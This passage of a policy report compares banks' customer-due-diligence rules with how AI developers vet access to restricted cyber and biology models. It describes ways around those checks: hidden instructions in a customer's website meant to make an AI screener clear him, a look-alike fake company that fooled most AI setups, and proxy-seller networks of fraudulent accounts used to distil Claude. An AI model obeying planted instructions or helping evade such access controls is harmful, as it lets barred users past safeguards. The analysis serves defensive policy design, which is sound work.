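An ownership register helps a developer only if its entries are true and the developer is allowed to read them. Findley and colleagues suspected that unverified registers were one reason for the lack of progress. Britain had opened its register to the public without asking owners for proof, and it included false entries such as one for a Mr Jesus Christ. Since November 2025, Britain has been phasing in identity checks for company directors and declared owners. These checks should keep out invented people, but a real person who falsely claims to be the owner can still pass.

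The EU had also required its members to open their registers to everyone. Its Court of Justice struck that rule down in November 2022, finding that public access seriously interfered with owners' privacy and personal data and that the rule's aims did not justify this. Under the directive that accompanies the new regulation, members of the public must show a legitimate interest to see a register, as journalists and campaigners who work on financial crime can. A firm may also qualify if it is about to do business with a company and wants to avoid a link to money laundering. It isn't clear that this would help a developer concerned about cyberattacks.

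The United States created a register of companies' beneficial owners and then abandoned most of it. The Corporate Transparency Act, enacted in 2021, required millions of companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit. In March 2025, after a series of conflicting court decisions, FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States, at first on an interim basis. On 11 August 2026 it announced a final rule that makes the exemption permanent, and said it would delete the information it already held about Americans. Mondaq's *FinCEN Finalizes BOI Reporting Rule* (2026) gives FinCEN's reasons as privacy, the burden on companies, and the ability to obtain information on American companies' owners.

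The exemption depends on where a company was formed. Mondaq's *US Corporate Transparency Act Beneficial Ownership Reporting Permanently Curtailed* (2026) notes that an American company need not report even if foreigners ultimately own or control it. Foreign companies that register to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners. In the chain of two majorities, a foreign applicant that registered there might have to name the people behind the parent. If the parent instead formed both the applicant and the holding company in Delaware, neither would have to report to FinCEN.

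New York still requires foreign limited liability companies that register there to file ownership information with the state, and banks still have to identify their customers' owners. National Law Review's *FinCEN Finalizes Corporate Transparency Act Rollback* (2026) predicts that banks will rely on their own checks now that the federal data is gone, and that further lawsuits are likely. The change matters less to AI developers than to the police, because the law never let the general public search the register, so developers would have had to ask applicants about their owners anyway.

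### Checking laboratories that order DNA

Firms that make synthetic DNA face a similar problem to AI developers. Nearly all their customers use the DNA for good, but a few orders could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Firms can screen the order, but they also need to know whether the customer is a real laboratory with a reason to want it. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, cite a test in which most firms that received orders from a fictitious organization filled them. They add that official guidance encourages firms to assess whether customers are legitimate but often leaves the criteria open to interpretation.

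Checks on customers are weak partly because they are expensive. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya et al., 2026) cites an estimate that checking the customer behind a suspicious order costs £73, compared with 53 pence for screening the order itself. When the paper was written, no country explicitly required firms to check customers.

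Acelas and colleagues tested whether AI could do the tedious part of customer screening. They collected 41 profiles of real researchers in the life sciences and gave each one a simulated order for a sensitive sequence. Five AI models, each with and without specialized search tools, then had to check what a human screener would: whether the customer worked at the institution named, whether it was a genuine life-science organization, whether the customer's email domain belonged to it, and whether the customer or the institution was on an American sanctions or export-control list. The models also looked for earlier work that would explain the order. Two of the paper's coauthors did the same job by hand for comparison.

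On the first four questions, the screener could raise a flag, raise none, or leave the question undecided. The best setup, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the search tools, was right 90.2% of the time and the humans 89.0%. With 41 profiles, the study could reliably detect only differences of roughly 10 to 14 percentage points or more, so the result rules out a large gap but not a moderate one. The comparison may also favor the AI. The researchers had refined the models' instructions over several rounds, whereas the humans had relevant experience but no training for this task. The lead author, who decided which answers were correct, could often tell who had written them.

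An accuracy of about 90% per question means more mistakes per customer than it seems to. If errors were independent, the chance of getting all four questions right would be

$$0.902^4 \approx 0.66$$

so about one customer in three would have at least one wrong answer in his file. Errors probably cluster on difficult customers, which would make the true share lower.

Acelas and colleagues sorted 126 errors by cause. In 40%, the screener did not follow the criteria, for example by not flagging a reputable Chinese researcher who used a personal email address. Another 26% were failed searches, such as missing that someone had changed jobs, and 21% were missing or incomplete answers. Clearer instructions should reduce the first kind of error.

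A human check cost $14.04 and took 15.6 minutes, while the best AI setup cost $1.18 and took 2.5 minutes, including a human's review of the AI's report. The AI accounted for ten cents of the $1.18. The rest paid for about 72 seconds of the reviewer's time to decide whether to ship the order, reject it or ask for more documents.

All 41 scientists were real and had left a public record, so the main test measures how well the screeners handle honest, well-documented people. Students and technicians would be harder to verify. For a small extra test, the researchers invented a customer and a company whose name and web address closely resembled those of a real Belgian biotech firm. All ten setups flagged most of the warning signs, but eight accepted the company, most of them after finding accurate information about the real firm and applying it to the fake one. A reviewer with 72 seconds to read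 a tidy report might well make the same mistake. Acelas and colleagues also warn that a customer could hide instructions in his website or documents telling the AI to clear him.

They suggest using the method to control access to AI models with biological capabilities, among other uses. It would suit the routine part of checking applicants. But none of the five tasks involved finding out who owned the institution, and the sanctions search would find a barred parent organization only if the applicant itself was also on the list. A front company with a real laboratory and published scientists could pass every check.

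### Registration, age and references

AI developers rely on a few kinds of evidence about organizations, and each proves less than it appears to. A business registration proves that a legal entity with that name exists, and the developer can look it up in a public source. It doesn't prove that the company does any business, or that the person who registered it runs it. OpenAI accepts either a registered or an operating address, and a registered address may be just a formation agent's office, which hundreds of companies can share.

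Anthropic asks some small testing firms to prove their age, which is harder to fake than registration. The requirement works best against people who need many accounts quickly, such as those who have used fraudulent accounts to copy developers' models. A patient buyer can get around it by buying a "shelf company", which an agent registered years earlier and left unused, or, with more money, a firm that has really been trading. The registration date stays the same when the owner changes, so a developer that relies on age should ask how long the firm has done testing under its present owners.

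A professional reference is stronger evidence because another organization has put its name to it. It shows that the firm did a particular job and that the client was satisfied. But it is worthless if the same person secretly owns both firms, so the developer has to check the client as well, and should find its phone number independently instead of using the one on the letter. This is difficult in security testing, where confidentiality may require a firm to black out the client's name before showing anyone a report, so the developer can't contact the client. References also describe past work, and a new owner can use the firm's good reputation until its clients notice.

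With little extra work, developers could ask each applicant for a restricted model to name everyone who holds 25% of the firm or can appoint most of its directors, to draw the chain of companies between those people and the applicant, and to report any change within a fixed time. An honest firm that a foreign investor has just bought would disclose the purchase. An applicant could lie, as on any other form, but the developer could then close the account for the false declaration alone, without having to prove that anyone had misused the model.

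## How do country lists compare with AI companies' regional and ownership bans?

Once a bank or AI developer knows who owns a customer, it has to decide how much the owner's country matters. FATF publishes two lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering, and banks take them into account. AI developers keep their own lists of the countries they serve. Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused companies in permitted countries if their owners are in countries it does not serve.

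### How a country joins a list and leaves it

FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions* gives three reasons for putting a country under review: the country stays out of its regional body or blocks timely publication of its evaluation; a FATF member or a regional body nominates it because of a specific threat; or it does badly in its mutual evaluation.

A mutual evaluation produces a rating for each of the forty Recommendations and for eleven "immediate outcomes", which measure whether the system works in practice. In FATF's July 2026 version of the criteria, any one of these results leads to a review:

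- 20 or more Recommendations rated non-compliant or only partially compliant;
- three or more such ratings among six core Recommendations, which cover the crimes of money laundering and terrorist financing, terrorist sanctions, customer due diligence, record-keeping and suspicious activity reports;
- low or moderate effectiveness on at least nine outcomes, with at least two of them low;
- low effectiveness on at least six outcomes.

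A country with excellent laws that its police never use would pass on the first two criteria and could fail on the others.

After a poor evaluation, a country has a year to fix the problems before FATF can name it in public. FATF's International Co-operation Review Group oversees the process, and four regional Joint Groups conduct the reviews. If progress is too slow, the Joint Group drafts an action plan in consultation with the country. According to a presentation by Uganda's financial intelligence unit, FIA (2025), the country joins the grey list when its leaders commit to completing the plan on time. The four countries that joined in 2026 did so 17 to 20 months after their evaluations, so they all had warning.

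To leave the list, a country must complete all or nearly all of its plan. Assessors then visit to confirm that the reforms are under way and that the government has the will and capacity to sustain them. If the visit goes well, FATF can remove the country at its next plenary meeting. Côte d'Ivoire completed this process in two years. allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* reports that FATF listed the country in October 2024, found its plan substantially complete in June 2026, and removed it on 30 October after a visit. Its reforms included closer supervision of banks and better access to information on company ownership.

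Others take much longer. FATF's June statement, *grey list* (2026), notes that every deadline has expired for Haiti and Cameroon, which made their commitments in 2021 and 2023 respectively. Still, most countries do get off. As of October 2024, FATF had publicly identified 112 countries and removed 85 of them, according to FATF's count as repeated in *"Black and grey" lists* by SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence unit. That is good evidence that countries will change their laws and institutions to get off a list, though it doesn't show that they have less money laundering afterwards.

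The ratings also partly reflect a state's wealth. The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* quotes FATF's president, Giles Thomson, as saying 84% of the outcomes assessed in the least developed countries were rated low. If applied mechanically, the criteria above would put most of these countries under review. FATF announced in October 2024 that its new round would concentrate on members, high-income countries and larger financial sectors, and would normally leave out the least developed countries. The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reports that two years later FATF agreed on tailored assessments for countries with little capacity.

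### The lists after October 2026

FATF updates both lists in February, June and October. The table shows them after the plenary that ended on 30 October 2026, when FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco and added no countries.

| List | Countries | What FATF asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Black list, with countermeasures | Iran, North Korea | Enhanced due diligence and restrictions on financial ties |
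| Black list, without countermeasures | Myanmar | Enhanced due diligence in proportion to the risk |
| Grey list | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, Virgin Islands (UK), Yemen | Take the country's weaknesses into account when assessing risk |

FATF has warned two of these countries. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* reports that FATF will consider countermeasures against Myanmar if it makes no further progress by February 2027, and unspecified "next steps" against Vietnam if it has not made tangible improvements by then.

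Countermeasures go well beyond close customer checks. According to *FATF Perbarui Daftar Yurisdiksi Berisiko Tinggi Tanpa Perubahan*, on the Indonesian site Head Topics, the measures against Iran and North Korea include barring their banks from opening branches or subsidiaries abroad, forbidding new correspondent relationships (accounts through which one bank makes payments for another), and limiting business and transactions with the two countries.

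### What banks must do about a listed country

FATF's June statement says that it does not ask banks to apply enhanced checks to customers just because they come from a grey-listed country, and that its standards do not envisage cutting off entire classes of customers. A bank should treat the country's specific weaknesses as one factor among several. If FATF has criticized a country for keeping poor records of company ownership, for example, a bank has good reason to examine a company from that country more closely than a salaried employee from the same place.

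National laws have sometimes been stricter. British firms used to have to apply enhanced checks to customers established in any country on either list, according to AAT Comment's *Updated list of high-risk and other monitored jurisdictions as of February 2026* (2026). The Basel Institute on Governance (2025) noted that the EU and Britain both used the two lists to compile their own lists of high-risk countries, which made it harder for banks to see when enhanced checks were needed. Britain changed its rule on 30 June 2026. A country's listing now makes enhanced checks compulsory only if the country is on the black list, according to HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026).

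Before the change, a London bank opening an account for a Kenyan tea exporter had to apply enhanced checks however harmless the business looked. Now it applies them only if it finds a high risk for some other reason, which can still include what it knows about Kenya. Grey-listing does not by itself trigger enhanced checks in the United States either, although National Law Review notes that separate rules require them for certain accounts of foreign banks.

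The British rule applies to customers *established* in a listed country, meaning companies that are incorporated or have their principal place of business there, and people who live there. Being born there is not enough. A Singapore company with an Iranian parent is therefore usually outside the automatic rule, though the bank must still identify its owners and consider the risk they bring.

FATF's black list does not ban all business with a country. India's central bank reminded its banks in November that FATF's advisories do not rule out legitimate trade with the countries concerned (Business Standard, *FATF takes four countries off grey list, retains Myanmar on high-risk list*, 2026). Sanctions may forbid a transaction that FATF's lists would allow, so a bank has to check both.

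### What grey-listing costs a country

Foreign banks and investors seem to treat grey-listing as a serious warning, although in theory it costs a country little. The best-known estimate of its effect comes from an International Monetary Fund working paper by Kida and Paetzold (2021), who used a machine-learning technique to separate the effect of listing from other influences on capital flows. According to AML UAE's *What are FATF Blacklist and Grey List Countries?* (2026), they found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP, or $3.8 billion for a country with a GDP of $50 billion. Foreign direct investment, such as building a factory, and portfolio investment, such as buying shares and bonds, each fell by about 3% of GDP.

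The number may overstate the effect of a listing, because FATF doesn't choose countries at random. A government that cannot supervise its banks may also be fighting a civil war or running out of foreign currency, and either would frighten investors even without a listing. A statistical method can adjust for such troubles only as far as they appear in the data. The number may also understate the effect. Evaluations come out well before a listing, so some investors may leave early, and a comparison of the years just before and after the listing would miss them. The average is also a poor guide to any particular country, since a small financial centre has far more foreign money to lose than Haiti does.

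It's even less clear how far the effects of listing are reversed after a country is removed. AML UAE, which sells compliance services, writes that they typically unwind, citing the United Arab Emirates, but gives no figures. allAfrica expects Côte d'Ivoire to get some relief from extra checks, but says cheaper loans and more investment aren't guaranteed.

If the estimate is even roughly right, though, a label officially meant only to make banks think more carefully has worked more like a penalty. A developer that publishes a list of risky countries should expect cloud platforms, resellers and other companies to be stricter than the list requires.

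### Anthropic's ban on regions and owners

Banks may serve customers from any country unless FATF, a government or their own assessment gives them reason for caution, whereas an AI developer with a supported-country list serves only the countries on it. A country can therefore be excluded even if the developer has found nothing wrong with it. OpenAI has kept such a list, and in July 2024 it began blocking API traffic from unlisted places, including China.

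A list of places is easy to get around if it is applied only to the customer's location. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) reports that companies from unsupported regions kept using its services through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Since 4 September 2025, the company's terms have therefore also barred any organization whose ownership structure subjects it to control from an unsupported region, wherever it operates. This includes any organization more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions.

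Anthropic gives several reasons for its ban. Chinese companies and others under authoritarian governments can face legal orders to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and they can't easily refuse, even if their staff want to. These companies could use the models to build products that end up serving a hostile military. They could also use the models to improve their own AI, for instance by distillation (training one model on another's answers), and then compete with American and allied companies.

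The argument about legal orders is the strongest reason for looking at owners. Even if Anthropic's reviewers confirmed that a Singapore subsidiary was an honest business with a clean record, a government could still give its parent company an order next year. The worry about competition is different, because a company that builds a rival product has not necessarily done anything dangerous. A bank that refused a customer for competing with American firms could not call the refusal a measure against money laundering.

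An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* at the time that the rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. That makes the rule harder to dismiss as a gesture, though Anthropic may also benefit a good deal from keeping its technology from competitors.

### The Treasury's 50% rule

Anthropic's threshold resembles one that American banks have used for years. The US Treasury keeps lists of people and organizations whose property Americans must freeze. Under its 50% rule, Americans must also freeze the property of an unlisted company if listed people or organizations together own 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly. Without this rule, a sanctioned person could avoid the freeze by moving money into a new company that the Treasury had not yet listed.

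The two rules differ in several ways that matter to an applicant.

| | Treasury's 50% rule | Anthropic's ownership rule |
|---|---|---|
| Whose ownership counts | Persons under blocking sanctions | Companies headquartered in an unsupported region |
| Size of the stake | 50% or more | More than 50% |
| Several such owners | Their stakes add up | Not stated |
| Control without a majority stake | Not enough by itself | Enough, if it comes from the ownership structure |
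| Consequence | Americans must freeze the property and stop dealing | Anthropic refuses service |
| Removal | A blocked person can petition the Treasury | No procedure in the announcement |

A joint venture owned equally by an American firm and a Chinese one can be treated differently under blocking sanctions and Anthropic's ownership rule. If the Chinese partner were under blocking sanctions, the venture would be blocked too. Under Anthropic's rule, a stake of exactly half is below the threshold, so access depends on whether the Chinese partner controls the venture, for example through a casting vote on the board.

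The Treasury traces majority stakes through each company in a chain, so its rule would cover the earlier example of two successive 51% stakes. Anthropic writes "directly or indirectly" without explaining how it calculates indirect ownership, but its test of control should cover that chain as well. Its 50% threshold depends on where the owning company is headquartered, whereas FATF standards trace ownership to a person. If a businessman in Shanghai personally owns all of a Singapore firm, the threshold doesn't apply, and Anthropic would have to rely on its broader wording about control to exclude him.

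The Treasury also has an easier job in one respect, because its rule starts from names that a bank can search for. Anthropic has to work out where each applicant's owners are headquartered and who controls whom, although Anthropic's verification application doesn't ask for owners. A false answer is likely to go unnoticed unless something else prompts Anthropic to investigate, and a barred company can also avoid applying by going through a proxy seller.

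### Weak states and powerful states

FATF's lists and a developer's ban both attach consequences to a country, but for nearly opposite reasons. FATF lists a state because it is too weak or too unwilling to control the firms and criminals on its territory, whereas Anthropic bars China because the Chinese state has so much control over its firms. A country's standing in a FATF evaluation improves if its authorities can quickly obtain a company's records, but Anthropic fears that the same power could be used for espionage. China is on neither FATF list, and neither is Russia, even though FATF has suspended its membership.

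A developer therefore shouldn't copy FATF's lists as if they measured the danger of AI misuse. The lists are relevant only to how much a developer should trust company documents. If a country has poor records of who owns its companies, a developer should put less trust in a registration certificate from there, just as a bank should.

The procedures differ even more. Côte d'Ivoire knew which ratings had counted against it, had a plan with deadlines, could argue its case to the Joint Group in person, and could expect an on-site visit. FATF's new round of evaluations also gives each country a roadmap with a timetable. Anthropic's announcement gives reasons for its rule but sets no conditions under which a region, or a company with owners there, could become acceptable. An affected company can try to change its owners but has no control over the laws of their country.

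FATF's procedure is partly political, since members can nominate a country and the plenary decides. But the criteria are public, and an outsider can compare a decision with the evaluation behind it. An outsider often cannot tell whether a country is missing from a developer's list because of a sanctions law, a security judgment, or a local regulation the developer wants to avoid.

Sanctions are the financial rules that more closely match Anthropic's ban, because both apply however safe the individual customer seems. But governments impose sanctions under laws that a court can review, whereas Anthropic's ban is a private company's decision about whom to sell to.

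### Is a flat ban better than vetting?

The best argument for a flat ban is that vetting may miss what matters. A reviewer can check a firm's history, references and present honesty, but not what a foreign government will demand of it later. A flat ban also leaves less to staff judgment, which is an advantage given how weakly banks responded to risk in Findley and colleagues' experiment.

The argument against it is that it turns away a great many harmless customers. Suppose that 1,000 firms with barred owners want access and that 20 of them would pass what they learn to a hostile military. Let $B$ be the benefit from serving one honest firm and $H$ the harm from serving one bad one. (The numbers are invented.) If vetting catches 80% of the bad firms and wrongly rejects 5% of the honest ones, as the bank's risk score did in the earlier example, it admits four bad firms and 931 honest ones.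 A ban is better than vetting only if

$$4H > 931B$$

so the harm from one bad firm must be more than about 233 times the benefit from one honest firm. If vetting reveals nothing at all, because any of the firms could receive an order from its owner's government, the choice is between admitting all 1,000 and admitting none. The ban is then better if

$$20H > 980B$$

or once the harm is more than 49 times the benefit. The case for the ban depends heavily, then, on whether vetting works and on how dangerous the product is.

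One bad customer of a model that writes working exploits could plausibly do more than 233 times as much harm as an honest customer does good. It is hard to see what harm a hotel chain could do with help translating its menus. Yet Anthropic's rule covers its services generally, so it excludes even a hotel chain with a Chinese parent. The best defense of the rule is the risk of distillation, because someone copying a model can learn from ordinary answers too, and a firm that says it translates menus may be doing something else. Even so, a developer could limit the volume of requests from such customers and watch for signs of copying before refusing them all.

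A ban can also push customers toward worse alternatives, as refusals by banks do. A barred company may switch to a rival's model or download one that no developer can monitor. The ban achieves little for security if the rival's model is just as good, but a clearly weaker model at least delays the company, which may be worth the lost revenue.

Instead of simply admitting or banning such firms, a developer could treat foreign control as a reason for enhanced checks and offer them a way to reduce that control. The US government does this with defence contractors. A foreign-owned contractor can keep its security clearance under a proxy agreement, in which the owner hands nearly all its voting rights to government-approved American citizens. The owner still gets the profits but can't run the company or see its classified work. An AI developer could ask for a similar agreement before giving a barred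 company's subsidiary access to a restricted model, and require that only staff outside the parent's control hold the accounts. Few firms would do this for a chatbot, but a large security company that a foreign investor had just bought might.

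## Who checks the user when access comes through an intermediary?

Banks and AI developers often have no direct contact with the people who use their services. A Kenyan importer who pays an American supplier in dollars goes to his own bank in Nairobi, which has an account at a New York bank that has never met him. Similarly, a hospital may use Claude through its Amazon cloud account, and Anthropic may never have heard of the hospital.

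FATF Recommendation 17 lets a bank rely on another firm's checks of a customer they share, while Recommendation 13 requires a bank that serves another bank to check that bank instead of its customers. AI developers have adopted neither rule in full. For their most dangerous products, they mostly require the final user to apply to them directly or deny that user access to the model.

### Relying on another firm's checks

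Suppose an investment adviser has known a client for ten years and introduces her to a bank. If national law permits it, the bank may rely on the adviser for three of the four due diligence duties: establishing her identity, identifying the owners behind her companies, and understanding the purpose of the account. The bank must get this information from the adviser immediately and be able to get copies of the documents without delay. It must also satisfy itself that the adviser is supervised and that his methods are reliable.

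The bank stays responsible throughout. If the adviser accepted a forged passport, the bank has failed to identify its customer, whatever the adviser promised. The bank also has to monitor the customer's payments itself (the fourth duty), because the adviser doesn't see them.

FATF distinguishes reliance from outsourcing, in which a contractor follows the bank's procedures under the bank's control. Anthropic's use of Persona to collect identity documents is closer to outsourcing. Anthropic would be relying on OpenAI if it admitted a security tester because OpenAI had already approved him for Daybreak Red. Neither company's published terms offer this, so a tester who wants both models must apply to each company. Applying twice is tedious, but the two companies ask for different evidence, and no supervisor examines how well either one checks it. Without that supervision, a bank in their place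 could not meet FATF's last condition.

### Vetting the bank instead of its customers

The New York bank in the first example is a correspondent bank, and the Nairobi bank is its respondent. FATF's *Guidance on correspondent banking services* (2016) notes that a large international bank may act as a correspondent for thousands of other banks. It could not investigate all their customers, and FATF does not ask it to.

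The correspondent instead investigates the respondent. Besides the usual questions about identity and ownership, it asks what kinds of customers will use the account, how much money they will send, and which of those payments the respondent considers risky. It also checks whether an independent auditor reviews the respondent's controls. If the risk is higher, it may read the audit, interview the respondent's compliance officers or visit its offices. Simplified checks are never appropriate for a foreign respondent that sends its customers' payments through the account.

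Once the account is open, the correspondent monitors the payments. If one looks unusual, it asks the respondent, for example, how long it has known the customer, who owns the company, and what the payment bought. FATF expects these questions to come after the payment has gone through, so the answers can't stop that payment, but they help the correspondent decide about the next one and about the respondent.

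FATF wrote the guidance partly because many banks wrongly believed they had to know their customers' customers. This belief, along with low profits and fear of fines, led some banks to close the accounts of whole groups of foreign banks, a practice FATF calls de-risking.

The rules get stricter as the final user gets more direct access to the correspondent's account. Ordinarily, the importer gives his instructions to the Nairobi bank, which passes them on. With a payable-through account, he can write cheques on the New York account himself. The correspondent must then be able to identify him, be satisfied that the respondent has checked him properly, and be able to get his file on request.

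The chain can also be longer. A small rural bank with no account in New York might send its customers' dollars through the Nairobi bank's account, an arrangement called a nested relationship. FATF allows this if the correspondent bank in New York knows that the rural bank is using the account, knows where it operates, and understands how the Nairobi bank controls it. The payment messages must name everyone involved. The correspondent must also look for nested banks that the Nairobi bank has not disclosed, because otherwise a bank that the correspondent would reject could use the account of one it has accepted.

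### What Danske's correspondents could see

In 2007, Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, acquired an Estonian business that served thousands of customers who neither lived nor did business in Estonia. These customers were very profitable. In 2012, 8% of the Estonian branch's customers were Russian, and they brought in 35% of its profit.

Bruun & Hjejle, the law firm that later investigated for Danske Bank, published its findings in *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank's Estonian branch* (2018). The firm examined about 15,000 customers and 9.5 million payments, and found major deficiencies in controls that had let through $235 billion, according to *Document of the Day* from GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Nobody has shown that all of this money was criminal, but Danske concedes that it had many customers it should never have accepted.

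The branch relied on correspondent banks to send dollars for it. These banks could see who was paying whom, how much and how often, so they could notice that a small branch in a country of 1.3 million people was moving huge sums for foreign companies. But they had no access to the branch's customer files and could not tell whether its staff had ever asked who owned those companies.

They also could not see what some of the staff were doing. *Rinse, Profit, Repeat*, by the journalists' network OCCRP, describes emails from 2009 in which Danske employees responsible for checking shell companies used private addresses to help sell about a dozen ready-made offshore companies in three months.

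Supervisors knew more about Danske's Estonian business than its correspondents did. *Exceptional release of cross-border payments made by banks in Estonia*, published by Estonia's central bank, Eesti Pank, reports that Estonian inspectors found serious shortcomings from 2007 onwards and informed the Danish authorities in 2007, 2009, 2012, 2013 and 2014. Supervisors seldom publish such findings, so a correspondent that searched public sources, as FATF recommends, would probably have missed them. Interviews might not have helped either. When Denmark's financial supervisor, the FSA, asked Danske's head of legal and its chief auditor about the Estonian business, both said it had no money laundering problems.

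Even so, in July 2013 one of the branch's two dollar correspondents ended the relationship because it was concerned about the non-resident customers. A Danish court ruling on the disclosure of documents identifies that correspondent as JPMorgan. The branch still had the other correspondent and continued to serve high-risk non-residents until the end of 2015, when it stopped under an order from the Estonian supervisor.

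A correspondent bank can be at fault for failing to monitor the payments it handles, even if the respondent lied to it. Danske pleaded guilty in the United States in 2022 to conspiracy to commit bank fraud, for misleading American banks about the branch's customers and controls. But New York's financial regulator had already fined Deutsche Bank $150 million in 2020, partly for failing to monitor its own dealings with the same branch.

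### Clouds, resellers and products

People reach AI models through three main kinds of intermediary.

| Intermediary | Example | Nearest arrangement in banking | What the developer may not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud platform | A hospital uses the model through its Amazon account | Correspondent banking | Who the hospital is, and on some platforms what it asks |
| Reseller | A firm sells access under its own accounts | A nested relationship, if the buyers sell it on | Who sends the requests |
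| Product built on the model | A company's code scanner sends its customers' files to the model | An ordinary respondent's account, or a payable-through one if customers can write their own prompts | Who the product's customers are |

The table leaves out the most important difference, which is that the Nairobi bank has a legal duty to check the importer, and a supervisor can punish it if it doesn't. The New York bank is checking whether the Nairobi bank obeys that law. A cloud company generally has no equivalent duty, so a developer that trusts it depends on whatever checks the company chose to make for its own reasons, such as getting paid.

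In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have filled part of this gap. It would have required American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and those customers' beneficial owners, to ensure that foreign resellers of their services did the same, and to report foreign customers who trained certain powerful AI models. The rule had not been finalized by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reporting requirement. The identity checks rested on a 2021 order, which the revocation did not affect. A final rule would have put cloud companies and resellers in roughly the position of respondent banks, though only for foreign customers.

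Correspondent banks can also see more of the final user's conduct than some AI developers can, because a bank sees every payment it makes. If a cloud company runs a developer's model and doesn't share the requests, the developer may not see how the model is used.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI shorten the chain

Anthropic handles access through cloud providers by making the cloud customer its own customer as well. A security team that uses Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft must create an Anthropic account and link its cloud account to it by running a command that proves the team administers the cloud account. The team then applies to the Cyber Verification Program on the same terms as everyone else. Anthropic doesn't have to rely on the cloud provider's knowledge of the customer, so it needs neither of FATF's two arrangements.

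Anthropic also restricts access through platforms that don't give it enough information. Customers of Google's Agent Platform must turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location they use. Amazon Bedrock, one of Amazon's two routes to Claude, does not yet support human review of automated safety flags, so for now only organizations that Anthropic has exempted from data retention can use the program there. These restrictions can shut out even an honest, fully verified customer if the platform cannot pass on the information Anthropic needs. A correspondent bank would similarly be right to refuse a respondent bank that could not answer questions about its payments.

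Linking works for a customer who uses the model himself. It doesn't help when an approved security firm serves clients of its own. Anthropic requires separate approval for each such service or product and sorts them by how close the client gets to the model:

- In a managed service, the firm's staff use Claude and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic accepts applications for these.
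- In a constrained product, the client uses something the firm built for defensive work but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts these too, but only with Defense Access, the lowest tier, and only if the firm lets it retain data.
- In an unconstrained product, the client can, for example, write prompts to the model. Anthropic does not yet accept these.

A firm that serves clients without approval can lose its place in the program.

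This follows the same logic as FATF's treatment of payable-through accounts, since the risk grows as a stranger gets more control. But FATF lets banks offer these accounts with stronger controls, whereas Anthropic keeps unconstrained products out of its program entirely. This looks a little like de-risking, because it excludes a whole class of products instead of assessing them individually. It is easier to defend than de-risking by a bank, since Anthropic has no supervised respondent to trust and describes the option only as not yet available.

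Clients still need to be checked even when they can't use the model themselves. A criminal could pose as the owner of a hospital's network and hire an approved firm to attack it. The firm's staff would run the model and review the report, but the report would still tell the criminal how to get in. For a managed service, Anthropic asks how the service runs, who operates the model and what the customers receive. Its published list doesn't include how the firm confirms that a client owns the systems it wants tested, though Anthropic may ask this during the review. A correspondent would treat that question as one of the most important, because it relies on the respondent to check its own customers.

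OpenAI's rule is simpler in that a customer approved for Daybreak may not resell it, build it into a product, or otherwise pass access on to clients or other outsiders. A company whose existing account serves the public may turn Daybreak on only for internal projects. Customers may test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, so a testing firm can apparently use Daybreak on a client's network if it doesn't share its access. OpenAI sends anyone who wants to serve outside users to a separate Daybreak Partner Program, but its description of the tiers doesn't include the conditions for joining.

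A total ban is easy to understand and easy to enforce once OpenAI discovers a breach. But many small businesses have no security staff and buy protection from someone else. A dental practice, for example, will never apply for Daybreak Blue and can benefit from the stronger models only through a product or service. How much good the restricted models can do therefore depends in large part on the terms for intermediaries.

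### Sellers that developers never approved

Rules for intermediaries bind only those that admit to being intermediaries. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic claimed in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the answers. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

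Anthropic does not sell to these companies. It says they bought access from proxy sellers, which spread the traffic over many accounts, some with Anthropic directly and some on cloud platforms. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers.

In banking terms, these would be undisclosed nested relationships. The average explains why checking accounts one at a time would find so little:

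$$\frac{16{,}000{,}000}{24{,}000} \approx 670$$

A programmer who uses an AI assistant all day could send 670 requests within weeks. Someone can see the pattern only by looking across the accounts, as JPMorgan did when it examined the whole flow from Estonia rather than one company's payments.

A limit of one account per passport holder would make such a network much more expensive, but the developer would have to demand passports from all its honest customers too. Anthropic took the narrower step of strengthening verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, which it says people exploited most often to set up fraudulent accounts. It also began sharing technical indicators with other developers and cloud providers. If a banned seller can move from one platform to the next, this sharing matters more than how well any single company checks its users. At Danske's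 branch, the departure of one correspondent achieved little.

These are Anthropic's own claims about its competitors. The company says it identified the laboratories with high confidence from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation by partners, but its post does not include evidence that an outsider could test. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported the accusation in *Fortune* the next day without a reply from any of the three. Many commentators were unsympathetic because Anthropic had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over books it was accused of downloading from pirate libraries. Their point is fair, but it has no bearing on whether the proxy networks existed.

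### Institutions that vouch for scientists

An intermediary can also help check users. A university knows its biologists far better than an AI developer does, because it has hired them, trained them and approved their experiments. *Know your scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes using that knowledge to control access to AI tools that design proteins and other biological molecules.

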